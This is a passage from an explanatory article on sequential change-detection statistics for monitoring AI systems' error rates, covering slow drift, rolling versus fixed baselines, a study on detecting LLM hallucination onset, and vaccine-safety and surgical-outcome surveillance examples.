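An error in the baseline can do more harm. If the operator estimates the normal error rate from 30 days of audits, the estimate is typically off by about 0.11 percentage points. Suppose the true rate has always been 2.2%, but the chart assumes 2%. The CUSUM designed for a rise to 2.5% then has almost no downward drift, and with the lower threshold it would raise a false alarm about every 100 days instead of every 5.5 years. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, reversed the usual approach to this problem by fixing the acceptable delay and then making false alarms as rare as possible. Some newer methods, called e-detectors, can limit false alarms without a full model of normal behaviour.

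If the size of the change is unknown, the operator can use a generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test. At each step, the test searches over all possible starting points and sizes, and uses the combination that fits the data best. This works for changes of many sizes, but a good fit is more likely to arise by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. Lorden proved a bound on the false alarms of such a test. If the smallest change of interest is a rise to 2.5%, that bound requires a threshold of about 24.4 instead of 13.8, which would lengthen the detection delay from 47 days to about 83. *Beyond boundaries* calls this bound overly pessimistic and gives a closer approximation, which adds only about 1.4 to the threshold of 13.8, apart from a constant, and would make the delay about 10% longer than 47 days.

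The GLR test also needs more computing than CUSUM. CUSUM uses only its previous total and the newest item, while the GLR test reconsiders all earlier starting points, so its work grows with every item. Limiting the search to a window of recent items solves this, but Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022) point out in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* that the window must be at least as long as the detection delay. They propose estimating the size of the change from a shorter window and using the estimate in the ordinary CUSUM update. All of these methods need little computing for one stream of 500 audits a day, so the difference matters mainly to operators who watch thousands of streams.

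### A test on generated text

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the delay bound to a language model's output, on a scale of words instead of weeks. Itkin treated the start of a hallucination as a sudden change within a single answer and aimed to raise an alarm as few tokens (words or pieces of words) after it as possible. Hallucinations were passages that human annotators had marked as unsupported. Of the 2,700 generated texts in the test data, 943 included one. For each token, the detectors received 33 measurements, including the probabilities the generating model had assigned to its words.

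Itkin estimated a KL divergence of about 3.5 per token, thousands of times the evidence in one audited item of the running example. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the bound on detection delay is log(100) / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. A different estimate of the divergence gave 1.6 tokens. Both figures are rough because the formula assumes rare false alarms and independent observations, and neighbouring tokens are not independent.

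CUSUM needs to know how likely each observation is before and after the change, which is hard to specify for 33 measurements at once. Itkin therefore trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, to judge whether each token was hallucinated, and used its output as the score in a CUSUM. These were the results at one false alarm per 100 tokens:

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the start | Share caught |
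|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single tokens | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees on single tokens | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a simple threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A CUSUM with a simple bell-curve model of the measurements took about 41 tokens to raise an alarm. The learned CUSUM was the fastest but caught the fewest hallucinations, and a detector that catches only the easy cases will look fast. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even a successful alarm often came when the passage was nearly over. The false alarm rate was also high, at one per 100 tokens, so a typical text of about 120 tokens would average more than one false alarm even if it contained no hallucination.

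Most of the improvement over logistic regression came from scoring each token better. Switching to decision trees shortened the detection delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding up evidence with CUSUM shortened it by another 4.5, while the recurrent network's extra context made no clear difference. The learned score captured only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token. Rescaling the score couldn't increase that amount, and adding measurements of how far repeated answers contradicted each other didn't shorten the delay. Itkin concluded that faster detection would need measurements that separate hallucinated from faithful text more sharply.

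## How long does it take to detect a change that grows slowly?

The delays calculated so far assume that the error rate jumps to a new level and stays there. When it rises slowly, the first weeks or months provide almost no evidence. If the filter's error rate rises by 0.5 percentage points a year, detection takes 259 days by a cautious estimate, and the filter makes about 460,000 extra mistakes in that time. A monitor that compares the filter only with its own recent performance would probably never detect the drift.

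### Evidence that builds up over time

*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends Lorden's delay formula to changes that keep developing after they begin. It assumes that observations are independent and that the operator knows what normal behaviour looks like. Each observation after the change adds to a total the KL divergence between the system's behaviour at that moment and its normal behaviour. An alarm becomes likely once the total reaches log(average run length). When false alarms are very rare, no chart can detect the change much sooner than this, and a version of CUSUM detects it about as quickly.

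For a sudden, lasting change, every item adds the same amount of evidence, so the rule reduces to Lorden's formula. Yakir, Krieger and Pollak (1999) had already proved a similar result for normally distributed measurements in *Detecting a Change in Regression*. In their analysis, evidence grows in proportion to the number of observations, n, for a sudden change and to n³ for a steady trend, so a trend produces far less evidence at first but soon catches up.

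The rule also covers faults that fade. If a system slowly recovers, each new item adds less evidence than the last, and the total may grow too slowly for reliable detection. Liang and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies if the evidence per item shrinks as fast as 1/n, because the total then grows only as fast as log(n).

### The delay for a steady drift

Let p be the normal error rate and s the amount by which it rises with each audited item. After n items, the error rate is sn above normal. For small rises, the KL divergence is roughly the square of the rise divided by 2p(1 − p), so item n adds about

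(sn)² / (2p(1 − p)).

The squares of the numbers from 1 to n add up to about n³/3. The first n items together therefore provide about

s²n³ / (6p(1 − p)).

Setting this equal to log(average run length) and solving for n gives

delay ≈ cube root of [6p(1 − p) × log(average run length) / s²].

In the running example, reviewers check 182,500 items a year, so a drift of 0.5 points a year makes s about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. With p = 0.02 and an average run length of 1 million, the delay is about 129,000 audits, or 259 days. By then the error rate has risen from 2% to 2.35%.

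After 130 days, the chart has accumulated only an eighth of the evidence needed for detection, and half of the total arrives in the last 53 days. A sudden rise of 0.35 points would take about 86 days to detect, a third as long, because each item would provide the full amount of evidence from the start.

Extra audits also help less with a slow drift than with a sudden change. Doubling them to 1,000 a day, with the same number of false alarms per year, shortens the delay for the drift from 259 days to about 209. For a sudden rise to 2.5%, doubling them cut the delay almost in half, from 47 days to 25. Accepting ten times as many false alarms, without the extra audits, shortens the delay for the drift only from 259 days to about 243.

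Hüselitz, Li and Munk (2025), in *Online jump and kink detection in segmented linear regression*, found a similar contrast between a jump in a measurement and a "kink", where only its slope changes. By their formulas, taking 10,000 measurements instead of 1,000 over the same period lets a detector time a jump with less than a seventh of the error, but only roughly halves the error for a kink.

### Total damage before detection

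A slower drift adds mistakes at a lower rate, but it causes more of them in total before the alarm because it takes longer to detect. If the error rate rises by 0.25 points a year instead of 0.5, detection takes about 411 days, which is 1.59 times as long. The number of extra mistakes is proportional to the speed of the drift multiplied by the square of the delay, so the slower drift causes about 26% more of them (0.5 × 1.59² ≈ 1.26).

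Smaller sudden, lasting changes also do more damage before they are detected. The delay is roughly proportional to 1/size², while the number of extra mistakes per day is proportional to the size. The total number of extra mistakes before the alarm is therefore roughly proportional to 1/size, so a change half as large does about twice as much damage.

| Change in the filter's error rate | Delay | Rise at the alarm | Extra mistakes before the alarm |
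|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise of 0.5 points | 47 days | 0.5 points | 235,000 |
| Sudden rise of 0.25 points | 180 days | 0.25 points | 450,000 |
| Drift of 1 point a year | 163 days | 0.45 points | 360,000 |
| Drift of 0.5 points a year | 259 days | 0.35 points | 460,000 |
| Drift of 0.25 points a year | 411 days | 0.28 points | 580,000 |
| Drift of 0.1 points a year | 756 days | 0.21 points | 780,000 |

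The table counts all mistakes as equally harmful and includes only those made before the alarm. While engineers look for the cause, a sudden rise of 2 points adds 20,000 mistakes a day, compared with about 3,500 a day for the drift of 0.5 points a year when it sets off the alarm. Quick repair therefore matters most for large failures. When the failure is small, most of the damage may already have happened by the time anyone starts looking.

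### How accurate the formula is

The cube-root formula is a first-order approximation that becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* and *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* describe software that calculates the actual run lengths, and list results from earlier studies. In the table below, measurements have a standard deviation of 1, every chart has an average run length of about 1,730 observations without drift, and drift starts when monitoring does. The last column applies the cube-root formula to the same cases.

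| Drift per observation, in standard deviations | CUSUM for a shift of 0.5 | CUSUM for a shift of 1.5 | EWMA, λ = 0.035 | EWMA, λ = 0.23 | Cube-root formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 345 | 470 | 317 | 440 | 564 |
| 0.001 | 231 | 317 | 215 | 297 | 355 |
| 0.005 | 87 | 112 | 84 | 106 | 121 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The formula assumes a stricter threshold than necessary, so it overestimates the delay for slow drift, much as it did for small sudden changes. The running example falls within the range of this table. Chance typically moves the filter's daily error rate by 0.63 points, so a drift of 0.5 points a year is about 0.0022 standard deviations a day, and 1 million audits take 2,000 days. Interpolating between the rows gives a delay of roughly 135 to 190 days for charts with well-chosen thresholds. During that delay, the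 filter would make about 125,000 to 250,000 extra mistakes. As with the 47 days for a sudden change, the 259 days are best treated as an upper figure for planning.

The formula fails altogether when the drift is so slow that a false alarm is likely to come first. Knoth lists three EWMA charts that raise an alarm after an average of 500 observations when there is no drift. With a drift of 0.0001 standard deviations per observation, they raised an alarm after 424 to 482 observations on average, while the formula gives 1,550. In the running example, the formula gives more than 1 million audits for any drift slower than about 0.023 points a year. A chart would still raise an alarm eventually, but the alarm would be very weak evidence that the filter had drifted.

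Other assumptions matter less or are harder to check. The approximation for small rises shortens the calculated delay in the running example by only about four days. Real drift may speed up, pause or reverse, and the delay must then be calculated from the actual sum of the evidence instead of the formula. Liang and colleagues warn that when data are dependent or their normal behaviour varies, a long average run length doesn't always mean that early false alarms are unlikely.

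### Which chart detects drift first

In the table, CUSUM and EWMA detect drift at similar speeds. For a drift of 0.001 standard deviations per observation, the best EWMA is about 7% faster than the best CUSUM. The settings matter more, since the same EWMA takes 38% longer with a larger λ. Charts set up for small shifts detect slow drift faster, while those set up for large shifts are faster when drift is rapid.

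*Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) compared these two charts with Shewhart's chart under a steady trend. Knoth reproduces its results for EWMA charts with an average run length of 465 observations without drift, and they show the same pattern. When the drift was 0.01 standard deviations per observation, a chart with λ = 0.133 took an average of 54 observations to detect it, and one with λ = 0.5 took 71. When the drift was 1 standard deviation per observation, the first chart took 3.6 observations and the second took 3.1.

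Shiryaev-Roberts also detects drift well. In Knoth, *Compute ARLs of Shiryaev-Roberts schemes under drift*, simulations of a chart with an average run length of 500 gave delays of 177 observations for a drift of 0.001 and 12.6 for a drift of 0.1. The cube-root formula gives 334 and 15.5. The simulated delays aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the chart allows more than three times as many false alarms.

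The generalised likelihood ratio test should have an advantage when the operator doesn't know what change to expect. Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, studied changes that develop over time and then level off. They proved that when false alarms are very rare, their version of the test beats CUSUM unless the change settles at exactly the size for which CUSUM was designed. In their simulations, with an average run length of about 870, CUSUM detected a shift that grew from 0.5 to 0.625 standard deviations in 24 observations, while the likelihood ratio test took 29. For a shift that grew from 4 to 5 standard deviations, the likelihood ratio test was faster, at 1.4 observations against 2.0. An operator who mainly worries about small changes therefore can't rely on the theoretical ranking.

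A chart can also be designed to detect a growing change, but this takes more memory and computing. The score for an item then depends on when the drift began, because an item audited on the 200th day of a drift should differ more from normal than one audited on the second day. Liang and colleagues give a small example in which one new observation moves the most likely starting point to an earlier date. Ordinary CUSUM can't make this revision because it has already discarded the earlier data. Their version keeps a window of recent observations long enough to cover the detection delay, so by the cautious estimate the filter's operator would have to keep about 129,000 audit results.

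Liang and colleagues tested a version that also estimates the shape of the growth, using COVID-19 case counts from three parts of the United States. They estimated normal behaviour from the 20 days before 15 June 2021 and allowed about one false alarm per 1,000 days. The chart stayed near zero at first and then rose almost vertically, crossing the threshold in all three places around late July. Nobody knows exactly when the new wave began, so the example can't show how long detection took. An epidemic is also easier to detect than most software drift, because exponential growth soon produces a lot of evidence.

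A theoretical guarantee can have little practical use when drift is slow. Yakir and colleagues proposed a chart that doesn't require knowing how the change will grow, because it uses the previous observation to estimate the current level. They proved that its detection delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer. But a single observation is a noisy estimate, and the chart's score rises on average only after the shift exceeds one standard deviation. In the filter's daily error rates, the shift would take about 15 months to grow that large, and an ordinary CUSUM or EWMA would detect it far sooner.

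### When the baseline drifts too

All these delays are for a monitor with a fixed baseline. Many operators prefer to compare a system with its recent past instead, so that the monitor adapts to new conditions. This can hide a slow drift completely, because the baseline moves with it.

Suppose the operator compares the filter's error rate with its rate 30 days earlier. If the error rate rises by 0.5 points a year, the difference stays at about 0.04 points however long the drift continues. By Lorden's formula, detecting a constant shift of that size takes about 3.2 million audits, or more than 17 years, by which time the filter would be getting over 10% of its items wrong. The chart would average about three false alarms in the same period, so it is useless for detecting this drift.

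Comparing the filter with its average over the previous 30 days is even worse. The middle of that period is only 15 days ago, so the difference is about 0.02 points, and detection takes four times as many audits. Longer gaps work better:

| The operator compares today's error rate with | Largest difference before the alarm | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| The rate 30 days earlier | 0.04 points | More than 17 years |
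| The rate 90 days earlier | 0.12 points | About 2 years |
| The rate 180 days earlier | 0.25 points | 298 days |
| The rate one year earlier | 0.35 points | 259 days |
| A fixed baseline from before the drift | 0.35 points | 259 days |

A rolling baseline detects drift as quickly as a fixed one only if it goes back at least as far as the detection delay. These figures also assume that the operator knows the earlier error rate exactly. An estimate from 30 days of audits is typically off by 0.11 points, nearly three times the difference that the 30-day comparison would have to detect.

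Some charts use a moving baseline by design. In *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026) compare each new measurement with a running average of the earlier ones. They list as an advantage that the chart can stay in control during "slow, steady changes". This suits their intended uses, which include measurements such as processor temperature that fluctuate during normal operation, but it would be a serious weakness in a monitor for the filter. With λ = 0.1, the running average lags by about ten days, so the drift would appear as a difference of only 0.014 points, compared with daily chance variation of 0.63 points.

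A rolling baseline also includes data from after changes that the monitor has missed. *The Cost of Learning under Multiple Change Points* (2026) describes how undetected changes mix old and new behaviour in the reference data, which makes the next change harder to detect. Attackers can exploit the same weakness in systems that retrain regularly.

A fixed baseline avoids this problem only if the operator recorded it before the drift began. Hüselitz and colleagues fit a straight line to the first measurements and look for later departures from it. If the error rate is already rising then, the line includes the rise and the detector treats further increases as normal. Yakir and colleagues note that this limit is unavoidable when the normal trend is unknown, because a change in slope present from the start looks the same as no change.

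A longer baseline period reduces noise but is more likely to include drift. *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013) found in simulations that charts without a known baseline detected a change faster when it came after 100 normal observations than after 25. In the running example, 180 days of audits would reduce the typical error in the baseline from 0.11 to about 0.05 points. But if the drift was already under way, the average over those 180 days would lag the current error rate by about 0.12 points. Checking the baseline period against an older record, if one exists, is therefore worthwhile.

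### The cost of keeping the baseline fixed

The drawback of a fixed baseline is that legitimate changes in the world can also set off alarms. In the earlier example, a larger share of spam raised a filter's overall error rate from 2% to 3%. By Lorden's formula, a chart with a fixed baseline would raise an alarm in about 12 days. If the operator kept restarting the chart without changing the baseline, it would raise another about every 12 days.

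Separate charts for spam and legitimate mail would prevent these alarms, because the error rate for each kind hasn't changed. Separate charts don't help when the correct answers change or when new messages are harder to classify. In those cases, the operator has to decide whether the higher error rate is acceptable and, if it is, set a new baseline.

A mixed approach uses a chart with the original fixed baseline to detect slow changes and adds one with a rolling baseline to detect large, sudden ones. With a 30-day comparison, the rolling chart could detect a jump to a 4% error rate in a few days. It might miss a jump to 2.5%, because detection takes 47 days by the cautious estimate, and after 30 days the rolling baseline includes the higher rate. If each chart allows half as many false alarms, the two together stay within the original limit, and the fixed chart takes about 263 days to detect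 the drift instead of 259.

The operator should change the fixed baseline only after an investigation and keep a record of every earlier one. Otherwise, a series of small resets can have the same effect as a rolling baseline. An operator who accepts a rise of 0.3 points four times has accepted a filter with an error rate of 3.2%, even if each decision seemed reasonable. A limit on the total rise since the first baseline would force a review before that happens, whatever the individual charts show.

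## How does drug safety surveillance test for harm repeatedly?

A control chart can monitor a system for as long as the system runs. Drug safety researchers usually test something narrower, whether a new product causes a particular harm more often than expected. They repeat the test every week or month because people keep taking the product in the meantime. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the researchers decide in advance how likely a false alarm may be over the whole surveillance period and set the threshold to match.

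### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A significance test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if researchers use it once. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, shows what happens when they repeat the test as data accumulate and stop at the first significant result:

| Number of looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
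| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than 5% per look because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. But it keeps rising toward 100%, and someone who keeps looking will eventually find a "significant" harm in a harmless product. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, simulated 10,000 trials and got the same 14% for five looks. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, trace the problem through the work of statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, who published a paper on it in 1969.

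The simplest remedy is to use a stricter significance level at every look. To keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, Pocock requires a level of 1.58% at each of five looks, or 1.06% at each of ten. In a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, the difference in tumour response at the fifth look was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1.58% level, so he called it "interesting but inconclusive".

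Software companies face the same problem when they compare two versions of a product and check the results every day. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) found in simulations of up to 10,000 observations that repeated testing could raise the false alarm rate to more than twice the intended level.

### The maximised sequential probability ratio test

Vaccine researchers often use the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which compares the number of harmful events so far, c, with the number expected if the vaccine were harmless, m. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give its form for rare events. Whenever c is greater than m, the test statistic is

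c × ln(c/m) − (c − m),

and otherwise it is zero. This is the log-likelihood ratio from the control charts, with one addition. CUSUM needs a size of change chosen beforehand, whereas MaxSPRT uses the increase in risk that fits the data best, which is c/m. That makes it a relative of the generalised likelihood ratio test. But it doesn't search for a starting point, because any harm from a vaccine can begin only with the first doses.

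Suppose researchers expect one seizure a week among vaccinated children and plan to keep monitoring until the expected total reaches 20. For a 5% chance of a false alarm over that whole period, the published critical value is 3.63. The last column below gives the p-value from an ordinary test that ignores the earlier looks at the data.

| Week | Expected so far | Observed so far | MaxSPRT | Ordinary p-value |
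|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.55 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 1.93 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 6 | 13 | 3.05 | 0.009 |
| 7 | 7 | 14 | 2.70 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 8 | 17 | 3.81 | 0.004 |

The ordinary test would raise an alarm in week 5. MaxSPRT produces a signal in week 8, three weeks later, because it corrects for repeated testing. In drug safety, a signal is a statistical warning that calls for investigation but doesn't yet show cause. The critical value is slightly stricter than a weekly schedule needs, since it allows for a test after every event.

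The standard test can also signal after a single event, if that event comes early enough. In this example, the first seizure would trigger a signal if it occurred when researchers expected only 0.01 seizures. Kulldorff and Silva consider a signal from one event inappropriate for vaccine surveillance, and show that requiring a minimum number of events can improve the test. With a minimum of six events, the critical value falls to 3.00, and the series above would signal in week 6. On average, this rule also detects a doubled risk slightly sooner and slightly more often than the standard test. Researchers must choose the minimum before they see the data.

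Small increases in risk need much longer surveillance. With an expected total of 20 events, the standard test has a 92% chance of detecting a doubled risk but only a 45% chance of detecting a 50% increase. Extending surveillance to 100 expected events raises the chance of detecting the smaller increase to 98%. The extension takes few extra resources once the system is running. Kulldorff and Silva argue that the time to a signal matters more in surveillance than the length of the study. Late detection of harm in a clinical trial affects only the participants, whereas a product on the market keeps affecting everyone who uses it.

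### A fixed budget and an average run length

The 5% limit applies to the whole surveillance period. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes how researchers calculate the critical value before surveillance begins, using the type of data, the number of looks and the amount of data they expect at each look. Surveillance ends if the planned total is reached without a signal. The critical value rises only slowly with the planned length of surveillance, from 3.47 for 10 expected events to 3.95 for 100 and 4.32 for 1,000.

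An average run length describes a monitor with no planned end. The filter in the running example averages 5.5 years between false alarms. Those alarms arrive more or less at random, so the chance of at least one is about 17% in a year and about 63% in 5.5 years. Keeping the chance over 5.5 years to 5% would require an average run length of about 107 years, and so a stricter threshold. By the cautious formula, that threshold would lengthen the delay in detecting a rise to a 2.5% error rate from 47 days to 57.

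A budget suits a question that will eventually be settled, such as whether a new vaccine causes seizures, but a filter has no natural end date. If its operator starts a new 5% budget every year, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 40%, so the operator again has to consider how often false alarms occur.

### A signal that held up

The Vaccine Safety Datalink links the records of several large US health care organisations for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel system does related work, mainly on medicines. Both count events in routine health records, so they don't depend on someone deciding to report a harm.

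In 2005, US regulators licensed a vaccine called MMRV, which combined the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine with the varicella (chickenpox) vaccine. Trials had found more fever after the combination than after separate injections, but hadn't settled whether it also caused more febrile seizures (convulsions brought on by fever). *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* describes how the Datalink team tracked six possible harms every week in children aged 12 to 23 months. The team calculated the expected number of seizures from children who had received MMR, with or without a separate varicella vaccine, between 2000 and 2006. It set the MaxSPRT threshold to keep the chance of a false alarm over several years below 5%.

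Weekly monitoring began in 2007, and the count crossed the threshold in the week of 11 February, about a year after the first doses in the data. By then, according to Pediatric News (2008), 59 seizures had occurred within 42 days of 25,779 doses, compared with an expected 38. Putting these numbers into the formula gives about 5.0, which is above the 5% critical value even for a plan of 1,000 expected events.

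The signal couldn't show whether the vaccine was responsible, so the team looked at when the seizures happened. The seizures clustered 7 to 10 days after vaccination, when measles vaccines are known to cause fever. Reviewers then checked the diagnoses against medical records. By February 2008, the team had compared about 43,000 children who received MMRV with about 315,000 who received the two vaccines separately on the same day. CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (2008) reports preliminary rates for those four days of nine febrile seizures per 10,000 children for MMRV and four for separate injections. The manufacturer, Merck, found a similar ratio in its interim data, but with too few cases to rule out chance.

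On 27 February 2008, just over a year after the signal, the CDC's advisory committee dropped its stated preference for MMRV. It didn't withdraw the vaccine, which was in short supply for unrelated reasons. The final study covered 83,107 children who had received MMRV and estimated a relative risk of febrile seizure of 1.98 (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. The Datalink team believed this was the first time real-time surveillance of this kind had detected a vaccine risk that a later study confirmed.

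Most of the delay came after the alarm, as it did with Facebook's ranking fault. The 42-day window also weakened the signal, because the risk of seizures roughly doubled for only four days. Seizures that would have happened anyway in the other weeks diluted the excess to about 55%. A narrower window might have triggered the alarm sooner, if the team had known which days to choose.

### Signals that misled

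In January 2023, the CDC announced that the Datalink had produced a signal for ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked blood vessel, in people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster. This time, researchers compared strokes in people within 21 days of vaccination with strokes in other vaccinated people who were in days 22 to 42.

*Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* reports that the signal weakened over eight weeks and met the criteria only intermittently, and that no other monitoring system had found it. *Ischemic stroke after COVID-19 bivalent vaccine administration* reports that data from the Food and Drug Administration, the European Medicines Agency and the French health system also showed no increased risk. The comparison period, days 22 to 42, may help explain the signal. During those days, people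 who had received the updated booster seemed to have fewer strokes than people who had not. If that rate was unusually low, by chance or for another reason, the first three weeks would look dangerous by comparison even if the vaccine had no effect on stroke risk.

Historical comparisons can go wrong for a different reason, which is that data collection changes over time. When the Datalink team was developing its methods, it tested them on an older whooping cough vaccine that was expected to cause more seizures than its replacement. The data showed a higher seizure rate for the replacement. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* explains that recorded seizure rates had been rising over the years, most likely because the participating sites had become better at collecting data and so recorded the newer vaccine's seizures more completely. An AI operator who improves error reporting during the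 year can expect a similar false rise in errors.

Sequential thresholds limit only the false alarms that come from chance, so they don't protect against a wrong expected rate. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that this form of MaxSPRT treats the expected rate as known without error. Suppose the filter's operator assumes an error rate of 2%, or 10 errors a day in the audit, when the true rate has always been 2.2%. After 100 days, reviewers will have found about 1,100 errors instead of the expected 1,000. The statistic is then about 4.8, which is enough for a signal even though the error rate hasn't changed.

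Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) reviewed the Datalink's experience and concluded that some false signals were preventable and the team had corrected their causes, but that others would occur in any active surveillance system. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 systems for near real-time vaccine surveillance and found that only 75% of studies dealt with confounding, or other differences between the groups that could explain the result.

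### Adjusting for who the patients are

A surgeon who accepts the sickest patients will have more deaths than one who turns them away, so a plain cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart would flag the first surgeon for taking hard cases. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) deals with this by scoring each result against that patient's risk. Its example is heart surgery, with 461 deaths within 30 days and an overall death rate of 6.6%.

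Let p be a patient's predicted risk of death before the operation, and suppose the chart should detect a doubling of the odds of death. The log-likelihood ratio then gives these scores:

- if the patient dies, ln(2 / (1 + p))
- if the patient survives, ln(1 / (1 + p))

For a patient with a 2% risk of death, a death adds 0.67 to the chart and survival subtracts 0.02. For a patient with a 30% risk, a death adds only 0.43 and survival subtracts 0.26. It takes about 34 survivals among similar patients to offset a death at 2% risk, but fewer than two at 30% risk. Otherwise, the chart works like an ordinary CUSUM.

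In surgery, detection time also depends on the number of cases. Based on Kulldorff and Silva's figures, MaxSPRT needs about nine expected deaths on average to detect a doubled risk. At a death rate of 6.6%, that is roughly 140 operations, which could take a busy unit months and a small one years.

### Bristol and Shipman

Two British scandals led the public to ask whether harm could be detected earlier. An inquiry found that more babies had died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary than at comparable hospitals. Harold Shipman, a general practitioner near Manchester, murdered patients for more than two decades until his arrest in 1998. In 2003, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied risk-adjusted sequential tests to both cases and to adult heart surgery.

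*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a chart comparing deaths among Shipman's patients with the number expected from other local doctors could in theory have raised an alarm at the end of 1985, almost 13 years before his arrest. The public inquiry identified 260 confirmed or probable victims. The 65th died in January 1986, so the alarm would have come after about 64 deaths, when about three-quarters of the victims were still alive. In practice, nobody could have run such a chart, because no one collected death rates for individual doctors.

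In a second analysis, a team at Imperial College London charted patient deaths for 1,009 general practitioners from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the threshold at some point. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, this analysis would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about him. That is far later than 1985, partly because the data began only in 1993.

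At a rate of eleven wrong alarms per 1,009 doctors, a national system would wrongly flag nearly 300 of the 27,000 general practitioners in England and Wales. The count also depends heavily on how the analysts set up the chart. Another analysis of the same 1,009 doctors flagged 33, which would mean more than 850 nationally. Most of these alarms reflect real differences between patients, so a stricter threshold would reduce them but also make the system slower to find another Shipman. The Imperial team found that death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors, even after adjusting for age.

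Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend such charts as a screening tool, followed by a cautious investigation that starts with the data and the mix of patients. The order matters because a mistaken accusation of murder does great harm, while checking care-home records is quick, does almost no harm, and would have explained most of the 12 alarms.

### What carries over to AI

**Expected counts work well for AI intermediaries.** In the earlier example where spam grows from a quarter of all mail to half, the expected number of errors in 500 daily audits rises from 10 to 15. A chart that recalculates this number from each day's mix would not signal a decline because of that change. The operator can use a single risk-adjusted chart instead of separate ones for spam and legitimate mail, and can also adjust it for other features that make a message hard to classify, such as its language.

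The adjustment must not use anything that the system controls. Suppose a hospital judges its triage tool by how many patients come to harm at each urgency level. If the tool starts to underrate sick patients, it will put more of them in level 3, and if the chart recalculates the expected harm for that level from recent data, the extra harm will look normal. Age and vital signs on arrival are safer to adjust for, because the tool can't change them. Similarly, an adjustment for the spam filter's mix of mail can safely use reviewers' labels, but not the filter's own spam scores.

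Comparison groups also work for AI systems, and an AI operator can often build better ones than a vaccine researcher can. The filter's operator can keep a copy of the original version and run it each day on the same 500 audited items as the current version. The reviewers' decisions can be used to check both versions, so this needs no extra audits, and a day of unusually difficult mail affects both equally. If only the current version gets worse, the cause is in the system. If both get worse together, the comparison won't reveal it, so the operator still needs a fixed expectation to measure them against.

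Replaying old cases works less well when an output changes what happens next. A copy of an old recommender can show which stories it would have chosen, but not how readers would have reacted to them. To measure those reactions, the operator has to leave a random group of users on the old version.

**The assumption of a stable product does not carry over to AI models.** Researchers monitoring the MMRV vaccine could add up seizures over two years because a dose in 2008 was essentially the same product as a dose in 2006. The Datalink team checked 113 production lots at its largest site and found that the extra risk wasn't limited to particular lots. An AI model can change for all its users overnight, in which case last month's evidence is about a different product and there is no unexposed group left for comparison.

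A test with a fixed starting point is slow to detect a change that begins long after the test does. Suppose the filter runs normally for a year and its error rate then rises to 2.5%. After 30 days at the higher rate, a MaxSPRT statistic that started on the day of the change would have reached about 8.7, well past the threshold. One that started a year earlier would have reached only 0.7, because the year of normal results dilutes the recent errors. CUSUM avoids this dilution by restarting from zero.

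The operator could instead restart MaxSPRT with every release, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If releases are weekly and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Keeping the yearly chance at 5% would require a limit of about 0.1% per release. The operator also has to know when a release has happened, and a change to a prompt or to the surrounding software counts as much as a new model. A risk-adjusted CUSUM that runs continuously is better for changes that nobody has recorded or that build up between releases.

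## Can complaints and incident reports reveal a failing system?

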